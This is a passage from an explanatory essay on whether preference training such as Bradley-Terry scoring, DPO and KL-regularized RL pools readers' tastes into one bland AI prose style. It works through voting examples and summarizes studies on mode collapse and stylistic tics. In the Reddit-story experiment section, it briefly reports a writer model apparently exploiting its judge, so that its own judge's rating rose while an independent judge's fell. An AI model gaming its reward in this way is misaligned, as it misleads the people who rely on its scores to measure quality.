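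A big enough camp wins under both rules. If the plain camp stays at 20 percent and the lyrical camp grows at the expense of the wry one, lyrical wins the majority contests once it passes 50 percent and has the highest Borda score once it passes 55 percent. Bradley-Terry scoring therefore gives the compromise only a small extra advantage in this example.

### How the mix of drafts changes the winner

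An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with. The figures for Profile B are for annotators who see plain, lyrical and wry drafts equally often, but a developer's pool of drafts may contain far more of one kind.

Compare how plain and lyrical do against each possible opponent. Against a wry draft, plain wins 72 percent of the time and lyrical 62 percent, so plain gains 10 points. Against a lyrical draft, plain wins 48 percent of the time, while another lyrical draft would win half the time. Against a plain draft, the figures are 50 percent for plain and 52 percent for lyrical. Plain therefore loses 2 points on every opponent that is not wry. If w is the share of wry drafts in the pool, plain leads when

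10w > 2(1 − w), or w > 1/6

With fewer wry drafts than that, Bradley-Terry scoring would put lyrical first, even though readers' preferences were the same. The winner in Profile B therefore depends on how many wry drafts the pool contains, although wry itself cannot win. In Profile A, plain leads lyrical by 10 points against every kind of opponent, so the mix of drafts does not affect the winner.

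Judges in sport have run into the same problem. At the 1997 European figure skating championships, Vyacheslav Zagorodniuk was in second place and Philippe Candeloro in third when one of the last skaters, A. Vlascenko, performed. Vlascenko finished only sixth, but the new rankings moved Candeloro ahead of Zagorodniuk. Balinski and Laraki recount that the outcry led the International Skating Union to change its rules. The new system counted head-to-head wins but also used Borda scores, so it could not remove the problem entirely.

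The mix of drafts in AI training is usually unplanned. A language model writes most of them, and it may produce dozens of versions of the same answer that differ by only a few words. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that under standard Bradley-Terry training, adding a near-duplicate of one answer can noticeably change the scores of the others, however close the duplicate is to the original.

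They also ran a small demonstration in which GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave those about romance the highest average score. When they added near-copies to the pool and retrained the model, keeping the simulated annotators' tastes the same, descriptions of art scored highest.

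Procaccia and colleagues address this by weighting each draft by how unusual it is. They treat all possible answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together. A draft's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other draft. In one of their illustrations, three drafts sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third draft is added, the first two weights fall slightly, to about 0.34 and 0.24, and the third draft and its copy share the remaining 0.42. Training with these weights kept the scores for food, art and romance roughly the same, with or without the copies.

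This remedy makes the outcome less arbitrary but does not necessarily help distinctive writing. Suppose readers from Profile B compare four plain drafts, four lyrical drafts and one wry draft. Only one draft in nine is wry, so lyrical comes first. Giving each style a third of the total weight would put plain back in the lead.

The remedy also depends on how the developer measures similarity. A measure that mostly reflects subject matter might treat all three station descriptions as near-copies because they describe the same place. It would then give the three little combined weight, even though they differ in the way that matters here. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that developers must decide when two answers count as close, though they no longer have to find duplicates.

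It is also unclear how much near-duplicates affect commercial assistants. Procaccia and colleagues constructed their Paris example to show the problem, and they say that ordinary answers to that prompt may not divide so sharply by topic. Their proof also assumes many comparisons between every pair of answers, but in practice an AI-written draft may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar drafts first, which would give each group more comparisons.

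### What comparisons leave out

Neither Borda's rule nor Copeland's takes account of how much people care. Suppose that readers in the lyrical and wry camps of Profile A value their favourite draft at 10, plain at 3 and the remaining draft at 0. Readers in the plain camp value plain at 6 and the other two at 2 each. The average value of the lyrical draft is then

0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4

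Wry also averages 4.4. Plain averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6, so the draft that wins every contest has the lowest average satisfaction.

But if the two larger camps valued plain at 8 instead of 3, its average would rise to 7.6, making it by far the best choice. The rankings, and so all the comparisons, would not change. In this example, plain has the higher average whenever those camps value it above 4. A developer who sees only which draft each reader picked cannot tell whether they do.

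Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They illustrate the problem with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. For the poorer minority, this information could determine whether they can afford to go. If each customer's choice counts equally, the assistant learns to leave out the grants.

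Their paper also describes a case in which Bradley-Terry training does rank answers by average value. Roughly, this happens when readers' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Pooling is then fairly harmless, because no answer is more divisive than any other. A bland answer and a distinctive one do not meet this condition. In the example, readers' values range from 3 to 6 for plain and from 0 to 10 for lyrical.

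Inconsistent choices can reveal something about the intensity of a preference. People who barely prefer one draft may pick the other nearly half the time, while people with a strong preference rarely will. If each reader in the example chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values as scores, the lyrical camp would pick lyrical over plain 99.9 percent of the time. The wry camp would pick plain over lyrical 95 percent of the time, although it cares less than half as much about the difference. Both groups are so consistent that most of the gap in intensity doesn't show up in their choices, and plain still wins by 58 to 42.

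Suppose that all the values are a tenth as large, so that even the lyrical camp picks plain about a third of the time. Lyrical then beats plain by 52 to 48, and the scores rank the drafts in the order of their average values. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study agreed with one another very little. Their inconsistency would help the scores in this way only if it came from weak preferences and not from random clicks, which contain no information about what anyone values.

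A developer could also reasonably aim for something other than the highest average value. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average, but a developer who cares about fairness might choose the first. In the station example, the lyrical draft is worth nothing to two readers in five, while everyone gets at least 3 from the plain one. A company that has to give all its users the same draft could defend the bland choice as fairer. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences can be dangerous. But a developer who has only comparisons makes this choice without knowing how much value it gives up.

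### What trained reward models do with split votes

The Borda result applies to an ideal case in which every answer has its own score and everyone's preferences are known. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) explains how far actual training is from this. In a typical election, every voter can rank a short, fixed list of candidates, but each annotator sees only a tiny part of an endless range of possible answers, and the reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged. It uses patterns in the text to do this, so what it learns from one prompt affects its scores on others.

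Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simplified reward model, which scores each answer by adding up a fixed set of features, can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. The unrestricted version of Bradley-Terry would never do this. A real reward model may therefore rank answers differently from Borda, which could help or hurt the bland draft.

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 24 percent of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39 percent in MultiPref, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

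The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to look for causes. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38 percent of the disputes in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Formatting, such as lists and headings, played a part in 20 and 32 percent, and aesthetic taste in 14 and 22 percent, including a dispute over two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". A dispute could have several causes, and the researchers inferred them from the texts without asking the annotators. These figures make it plausible that style divides people, but they do not show that the same annotators would disagree the same way again.

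A good reward model should at least score two answers closer together when people disagree about which is better, but Zhang and colleagues' models did not, even after training on every individual vote. They also measured how well a small gap in scores identified the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The results were between 0.44 and 0.49 for their Bradley-Terry models, and 0.49 and 0.40 for two larger public reward models, so the gap was, if anything, slightly larger on the disputed pairs.

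This may be because answers that divide people tend to differ in obvious ways. In one disputed pair, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other 53. If annotators usually prefer longer answers, a reward model may learn to score length highly and give the long answer a much higher score here too, even though people disagreed.

AI judges also often picked a winner when annotators disagreed. Given a standard prompt for comparing two answers, a language model did so in 74 percent of the disputed MultiPref pairs, about as often as in the pairs on which annotators agreed. In HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57 percent of disputed pairs and 65 percent of those on which annotators agreed. Developers who replace annotators with AI judges may therefore lose information about disagreement before they train a reward model.

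These results confirm that training hides disagreement, but they do not show that it favours bland answers. A model that always prefers the longer answer may be following the taste of a majority, as it could if a large group of readers preferred lyrical writing. To test directly whether training favours blandness, researchers would need to know which answers were compromises and which were some readers' favourites, and two answers per prompt are too few for that.

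### More than one acceptable answer

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge answers to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, from three different language models, and three people judged them. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, accepting as many as they liked, and briefly explained why.

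On 85 of the prompts (79 percent), at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority. A rule that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. Chua and colleagues conclude that this hides a consensus that more than one answer is valid, and that forcing people to choose a winner may create agreement that did not exist.

The 79 percent figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65 percent of the answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Chance would also have produced about 20 prompts with two or more unanimously accepted answers, close to the actual 23. The numbers therefore show that participants were easy to satisfy, but not that they agreed on which answers were valid. The written explanations are better evidence, since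 participants often gave specific reasons for accepting an answer that did not come first.

Chua and colleagues also report that choosing a single winner distorts which answers seem popular. Answers in position A won on 57 prompts, those in B on 36 and those in C on 14, even though B received the most acceptances overall. But 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place, so much of A's apparent lead may come from how the researchers broke those ties.

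The study concerns cultural and practical questions more than style, and participants did not say which of the acceptable answers they liked best. It therefore cannot show whether the winners were bland. In two of the four examples the paper describes in detail, the winning answer gave practical advice and displaced one that tried to balance several points of view. Critics of pooling would have expected the balanced answer to win.

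## How training turns a small lead into a single voice

In Profile A, one reader in five prefers plain prose to lyrical or wry, and Bradley-Terry scoring puts plain ahead of both by only about 0.4. A lead that small would hardly matter if the finished model still wrote in all three styles. The critics' third premise is that training magnifies the lead until only one voice is left.

### How a lead of 0.4 grows

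The formula given earlier for the ideal policy shows how this could happen. With π_base for the old probabilities and π* for the new ones, it reads

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(βr(y))

For two answers, A and B, with scores r_A and r_B, this gives

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_base(A) / π_base(B)] · exp(β(r_A − r_B))

Plain's lead of 0.405 is the logarithm of 1.5, the 60-to-40 odds by which it beats each rival. Every extra unit of β therefore multiplies plain's advantage over lyrical, and over wry, by another 1.5. If the starting model writes each style a third of the time, plain's final share is

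1.5^β / (1.5^β + 2)

This comes to 43 percent at β = 1, 79 percent at β = 5 and 97 percent at β = 10. At β = 10, lyrical and wry answers share the remaining 3 percent, although four readers in five prefer one or the other. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that when β is large, a flaw in pooling that looks minor in the scores can become a large one in the model's behaviour.

Training on majority labels widens the gap between plain and lyrical. When training uses individual votes, the gap stops growing at 0.405, because a larger gap would predict fewer lyrical wins than the data contain. But if each label records the majority view of all readers, plain wins every recorded comparison with lyrical, and the fit keeps improving as the gap grows without limit, just as if readers had been unanimous. Majority labels from small panels produce a gap between these two extremes. In a panel of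 five random readers from Profile A, the majority would favour plain over lyrical 68 percent of the time, which gives a gap of 0.77.

| Optimization strength | Plain's share, individual votes | Plain's share, panels of five | Plain's share, majority of all readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 43% | 52% | approaches 100% |
| β = 5 | 79% | 96% | approaches 100% |
| β = 10 | 97% | 99.9% | approaches 100% |

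In practice, developers stop training early or penalize very large scores, so the gap stays finite. But its size then depends on when they stop, not on how many readers disagreed.

The result also depends on how often the starting model uses each style. If it writes plain answers only 10 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between lyrical and wry, training raises the plain share to 46 percent at β = 5 and 87 percent at β = 10. A bland style that the starting model rarely uses can therefore stay in the minority unless training is strong.

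In Profile B, 52 percent of readers prefer lyrical prose, but plain prose still leads it by only 0.08. With equal starting shares and β = 10, the model would write plain answers 70 percent of the time and lyrical ones 30 percent. Wry prose, the favourite of 28 percent of readers, would appear in fewer than one answer in a thousand.

### Preference collapse and a remedy

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer the other. A model trained only to earn the highest average score would give the first answer every time, because any chance of giving the second would lower its average.

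The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this but causes its own distortion. If 70 percent of people prefer apples to oranges and the starting model already suggests apples 80 percent of the time, then at β = 1 the trained model suggests apples 90 percent of the time. Training in effect counts the preference for apples twice. This would happen even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly.

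To see how lopsided starting models are, Xiao and colleagues had two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, write pairs of answers to the same prompts. The models usually assigned one answer in a pair a far higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that differences in length explain much of this. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces, so a longer text is usually far less probable than a short one. The finding is also little evidence about style, because a model could write lyrically half the time while spreading that half over millions of different texts, each very improbable.

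Their remedy, preference matching, gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, which is the share of choices that the scores themselves imply. They worked out what bonus R(π) a developer would have to add to each answer's score to get this result, where π is the answer's probability. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not raise the average total. This requires r + R(π) + π·R′(π) to be the same for every answer. Under the matching policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Putting that into the condition and solving it gives

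R(π) = −log π

plus terms that make no difference to the outcome. The bonus is larger for rarer answers, and its average is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of variety. Ordinary training gives the same result if β is 1 and the starting model considers every answer equally likely, which is the 43 percent case in Profile A.

Matching stops the amplification but not the pooling. In Profile A, it would produce plain answers 43 percent of the time and each of the other two styles 29 percent of the time. If a model instead used each style as often as readers rank it first, it would write plain answers 20 percent of the time and each of the other two styles 40 percent of the time.

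Matching is also hard to put into practice. A bonus for rare answers encourages gibberish, because most possible strings of text are gibberish. In the first version, OPT-1.3B's perplexity rose from about 7 to 2,344, and lower perplexity generally means more natural text. Xiao and colleagues then restricted the bonus to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. This version reduced the mismatch between the model's choices and the reward model's by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. But Llama's answers became more than twice as long on average, and their reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so it is unclear whether the writing became more varied.

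### A target with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target of training is itself narrow under common settings, so even an algorithm that reached it perfectly would produce little variety. ("KL" stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and a mode is a cluster of similar answers.) Researchers often blame lost variety instead on the training algorithm, which might find one good kind of answer and stop exploring.

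GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that each equal increase in an answer's score multiplies its probability, relative to other answers, by the same factor. They mention a penalty weight of 0.001, which corresponds to β = 1,000 in the formula above. At that weight, a score lead of 0.01 makes one answer about 22,000 times as likely as another that was equally likely before training.

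Their second reason applies when two answers have the same score. The exponential factor is then the same for both, so training doesn't change their relative probabilities, however large β is. If annotators liked plain and lyrical prose equally but the starting model wrote plain prose nine times in ten, preference training would preserve that ratio. A model's dominant voice can therefore come from the starting model rather than from annotators' preferences.

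The correction raises the scores of good answers that the starting model seldom writes, just enough to make them as likely as a good answer that it writes often. The developer still has to decide what counts as good. If the cutoff is a pooled score, answers in a divisive style may fall below it and not have their scores raised.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues. They blame the penalty for the pressure toward one outcome, whereas the 2026 paper attributes it to the goal of maximizing the average score, which the penalty opposes. The formula allows for both explanations. When β is large, differences in score dominate, and when it is small, the starting model's habits do.

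*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal policy gives some probability to every answer the starting model could have produced, and describes this as avoiding collapse. But that probability can be too small to help a reader who likes lyrical prose. At β = 10 in Profile A, lyrical answers have a share of 1.7 percent, so a user who asked for ten descriptions of the station would have about a 16 percent chance of getting at least one lyrical description.

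### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

These formulas describe the ideal end point of preference training, which real training may never reach. To find out at which stage a model narrows, researchers need copies of it from before and after each stage. Few developers release these copies, but the Allen Institute for AI released them for Olmo 3, along with its training data.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, all descended from one base model. The versions belong to three lineages:

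- Think learned to reason before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 2.3 million examples from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks followed.
- Instruct answers directly. It started from Think's fine-tuned model and trained on about 2.2 million further examples from more varied sources, including several GPT models, before its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
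- RL-Zero skipped both SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It has six versions, trained for different kinds of task.

The researchers gave each model prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, contested questions and stories. They collected 16 answers to every prompt and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, using a separate model that turns each text into a point in space. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

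| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In both lineages that had every stage, the largest loss of variety came from imitating examples (SFT), before any preference training. DPO removed 37 percent of the variety that remained after SFT in Instruct, compared with about 10 percent in Think. Karouzos and colleagues believe Think had little left to lose by then, which fits with how close the two lineages were at the end. The order of the stages may therefore affect how much of the loss each one seems to cause, and DPO might have looked like the main cause if it had come first.

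The 38 percent figure for Instruct also needs care, because Instruct started from a model that had already lost 62 percent, so its own fine-tuning restored 24 points. More varied examples probably helped, but any further training of such a narrow model might have helped too. The two lineages also differed in more than their number of sources, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of using only two teachers.

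Other evidence makes that effect plausible. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested whether imitation always narrows a model. It divided the rate at which two of a model's answers to the same prompt coincide by the rate among people, so a ratio of 2 means the model has in effect half as many different answers as people do. For three of the four models tested, the median ratio on survey questions was between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning. After enough training on real people's answers, it was close to 1 for all four.

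Skobelev and colleagues got similar results with computer programs, where some models had started out more varied than human programmers. They also proved that as a model learns to imitate its examples more exactly, its variety must approach theirs. A model fine-tuned on two closely related teachers should therefore end up about as narrow as they are. Survey answers and programs are far from literary prose, but the proof does not depend on the kind of text.

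Story writing lost about as much variety as the other tasks, though it had more to begin with. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt had about 6.9 effective modes, meaning they were as varied as 6.9 completely different stories. After full training, Think's and Instruct's stories each had about 2.6, yet they won more than 97 percent of comparisons with the base model's. RL-Zero's stories kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

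A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged these comparisons, and it may share some preferences with the models it judged. Some of the lost variety may also have been worthless, since a base model can stray from its prompt in many different ways. Karouzos and colleagues could separate the variety lost by removing wrong answers from the variety lost among right ones for tasks with checkable answers, but not for stories. When they looked only at correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss remained in one programming test, but 83 percent remained in a test of following instructions.

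The main measure also did not capture voice. Two stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper may count as similar even if one is lyrical and the other wry. A separate measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think's stories, while variety in meaning fell. The trained models seem to have written similar stories in different words. That is a serious loss of variety, but not quite the one the critics describe.

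The link to pooled human taste is weaker still, because models produced or judged much of the preference data. Think's DPO stage used Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's and treats the stronger model's as better. Instruct's DPO stage also used pairs judged by GPT models. Human annotators did not vote on these pairs, so the 23 points Instruct lost at this stage don't measure the effect of human disagreement. The AI judges may have absorbed pooled human preferences from their own training, but the study could not test that.

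### Elias and the lighthouse

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) shows how similar AI stories can be. Hamilton and Mimno gave five short requests for a story to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute. They ran each request 1,000 times per model, which produced 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51 percent, and 26.5 percent had a character named Elias. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

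Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the frequency of these words in training data, from before or after pre-training, cannot explain how often models use them. They note in their abstract that the words are rare in published books and pre-training text but occur in preference data that all current models have probably used. A reader could easily conclude from this that preference data taught models to write about Elias, which is a stronger claim than their analysis makes.

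This check was possible only for Olmo 3, whose data are public. Of the 78,958 stories in its later training data, 3,053 contained one of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0 percent in the SFT data to 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data, but even in that last stage about nine stories in ten had none of the words.

Preference training could still be responsible, because it can amplify a mild preference instead of just copying frequencies. Suppose a model wrote gentle stories about lighthouse keepers 3 percent of the time after SFT. Raising that share to 88 percent would mean multiplying the odds by about 240. At β = 10, the formula gives a required score lead of 0.55, which means winning only 63 percent of comparisons with other stories.

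Whether anyone had such a preference is unknown. In each pair of answers, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the accepted story. If Elias appeared just as often in the rejected stories, DPO would not have directly trained the model to favour him. Counting words in both would be a simple test of the idea. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the training stories, and toward the safest material that remains. If so, the lighthouse would come more from safety training than from a compromise between readers' tastes.

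The requests gave no subject, so the study also exaggerates how alike a typical user's stories will be. The 11 words are names, jobs and a place, so they show that the stories share material, but not necessarily a voice.

### Training on readers' votes

An experiment from October 2026 comes closer to the critics' claim because it began with the judgments of many human readers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used stories that people had posted on Reddit in reply to writing prompts. When two stories answered the same prompt, the one with more votes counted as better. The researchers trained a large AI judge on 21,000 such pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79 percent of new pairs. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges.

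Each smaller judge trained a story-writing model through online DPO. The model produced two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and the model learned from the choice before producing new pairs. The large judge's ratings of the stories rose a great deal. But at the best-rated stage of one run, 94 percent of the stories had the same opening line. These stories answered many different prompts, so the repetition is more striking than the loss of variety among Olmo's answers to a single prompt. Styles also converged in training with the other type of judge, which reasoned before giving a verdict.

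The settings were strong by the standards of Profile A. The researchers mostly used a penalty weight of 0.02, equivalent to β = 50, and tried values equivalent to 10 through 500. The writer's peak rating was 357 at the weakest of these settings and 1,122 at the strongest. A developer who chose a setting by such ratings would have good reason to pick a strong one. But Raychev and colleagues did not report how the convergence changed with β, and they examined the wording of stories in only two of their setups.

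The readers on Reddit probably did not want that opening line. The judge compared two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt, so it could not penalize a line for appearing in hundreds of other stories. The writer may also have found a phrase that the judge overrated. Another run showed signs of this kind of exploitation. Late in training, the writer's rating from its own judge kept rising while its rating from the large judge fell from 803 to 501. No people read the finished stories, so nobody knows whether readers would have found them bland, pleasant or irritating.

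The experiment also had no comparison group trained on individual taste. The formula implies that a model trained hard enough on one reader's choices would also settle on one voice, because a single score would still determine which answers gain probability. Pooling affects which voice the model settles on. To isolate that effect, researchers could train some models on everyone's votes and others on one reader's choices, with the same β, and then ask a new group of readers which stories they merely accept and which they love.

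## Is the recognizable AI style a bland average?

Readers who dislike AI prose often complain that it is cautious and generic. They also complain that it is mannered, repeating a few devices such as "It's not X, it's Y" so often that they distract readers. The critics' fourth premise, that pooled taste produces the style people complain about, fits the first complaint much better than the second.

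In Profile A, plain prose wins because readers who prefer lyrical prose and those who prefer wry prose both find it acceptable. A showy device that irritates many readers should lose votes, as the lyrical draft does, so averaging alone does not explain mannered prose.

In *LLM Voice* (2026), the software writer Martin Fowler complains that AI prose is both bland and easy to recognize. He would rather read a colleague's clumsy English than a "smooth but soulless" machine translation. He also jokes that AI prose gives itself away by its "load-bearing tapestries", and says he loses the desire to keep reading when he notices the voice. But he does not fully trust this reaction, because he also bristles at new expressions he hears people use. Measuring the prose is a better way to tell which complaint is right.

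### Measuring the style

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of British texts in many genres, from journalism to romance, and asked them to continue in the same style. The researchers then compared each continuation with what the author had written next, using six scales that the linguist Douglas Biber built in 1988 from 67 grammatical features. One scale runs from "involved" prose, which has short words and many verbs such as "assume" and "believe", to "informational" prose. An author's own style also varies from one part of a text to the next, so the researchers measured each model's shift against that variation.

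Most models moved the texts in the same directions. Their prose was more informational than the authors', and it relied less on context to show what words like "there" or "later" referred to. Base models generally stayed closer to the originals. The base version of Llama 3.1 drifted about as much as the human authors did.

This supports the complaint about generic prose, since a memoir that explains everything loses some of its author's manner. But pooled votes may not be the cause of the generic style. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the long set of instructions that OpenAI had written for ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under a short instruction. A company can evidently change a model's style a great deal just by describing the assistant it wants.

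Some continuations were also more ornate than the originals. In a memoir about hope, the author continued one passage by reflecting, in fairly plain words, on having used "hope" as a "try" word. GPT-4.5's continuation called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving".

In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted a single device, the "not X, but Y" family of constructions, in passages by three Claude models and by human writers in seven genres. Epanorthosis is the classical name for a speaker's correction of something just said.

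| Genre | Human uses per 10,000 words | AI uses per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Only the gaps for speeches and informal answers were too large to be easily explained by chance, and Boggia notes that neither would pass a stricter test that accounts for all seven comparisons. The samples were small, with 17 AI passages for speeches, and the human speakers included Jefferson and Lincoln. If the pattern holds, though, the models vary more between these genres than the human writers do, whereas averaging should make genres more alike. The models used the device about 26 times as often in speeches as in informal answers, compared with less than twice as often for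 the human writers.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,744 research papers on language technology from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" became more than seven times as common, rising from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words, while "instead of", which has a similar meaning, became less common.

The researchers also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. In a sample of papers from 2019, "rather than" appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words in the originals, 0.08 times in the versions by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 1.98 times in those by the much newer GPT-6-sol. Readers' average taste can hardly have changed that much in two years. If human preferences explain the habit, something else must have changed, such as who judged the answers or how hard OpenAI trained on their judgments.

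### Correct but unneeded

An unusually frequent phrase isn't necessarily a fault, since each use may serve a purpose. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, checked this for the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it at between 2.5 and 9.2 times the rate found in a collection of human texts. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 sort 307 of the uses with a decision tree, based on whether the context gave any reason to bring up X and whether rejecting it told the reader anything new.

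Only 1.3 percent of the uses were wrong, but 52.8 percent were correct but unnecessary, compared with a third of the 33 human uses classified with the same tree. One model wrote that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won", but because he had spent two decades earning his redemption. Nobody had suggested that the title was only about winning, and a team does get the title by winning the final.

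Peng and colleagues did not ask readers whether such sentences bothered them, but Zamaraeva and colleagues did. Their two readers, who had co-written the paper and expected the 2026 texts to annoy them more, judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" without knowing which papers the uses came from. Almost none of the 2019 uses annoyed them, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses did. The annoying uses tended to belittle the rejected alternative or reject a position that no competent researcher would hold.

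The two readers seldom agreed about which uses were annoying. Yet about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one that annoyed each of them. The two findings fit together, because a typical 2026 paper has about seven uses. If a reader objects to each one with a probability of 10 percent, the chance of at least one objection is

1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%

Pooling could do damage here. Suppose three annotators vote on each use separately, and each objects to one in ten, independently of the others. A majority would then object to fewer than 3 percent of the uses, even though about half the papers would irritate any given annotator. But a single annotator judging one sentence at a time would still approve nine uses in ten, so most of the problem comes from judging short pieces of text separately.

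### One house style or several?

If pooled taste produced the AI style, models from different companies should write alike, at least if their annotators have similar tastes. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that they do. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each from every model, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where identical texts score 1. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

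Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that such scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence.

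The stricter comparison still showed some convergence. Pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of metaphors, rivers and weavers, but 90 percent of the answers from 43 of their models used a river and only 3 percent used anything related to weaving.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether comparing time to a river so often is a fault of the models. People have made the comparison since Heraclitus, and they might make it just as often if asked. The researchers tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

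A simpler experiment doesn't rely on similarity scores and includes human answers for comparison. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and also to pick any word. Each model answered each request up to eight times. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95 percent of those for tools. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

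"Oak" and "hammer" are very bland answers. But when the models could pick any word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity", which is odd if the AI style is a bland average. The word is rare, ranking 113th in frequency among the 122 different words the models chose, and it is the kind of word people pick when they want to seem interesting. This shared choice suggests that prose can be mannered and generic at the same time.

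The models' habits also differ. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected more than 1.1 million poems from 16 models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems, but other common words and phrases varied by model family. Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26 to 53 percent of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2 percent. One of OpenAI's open models used "quiet" in 66 percent of its poems. Mistral's Ministral models opened one poem in six with "In twilight's hush".

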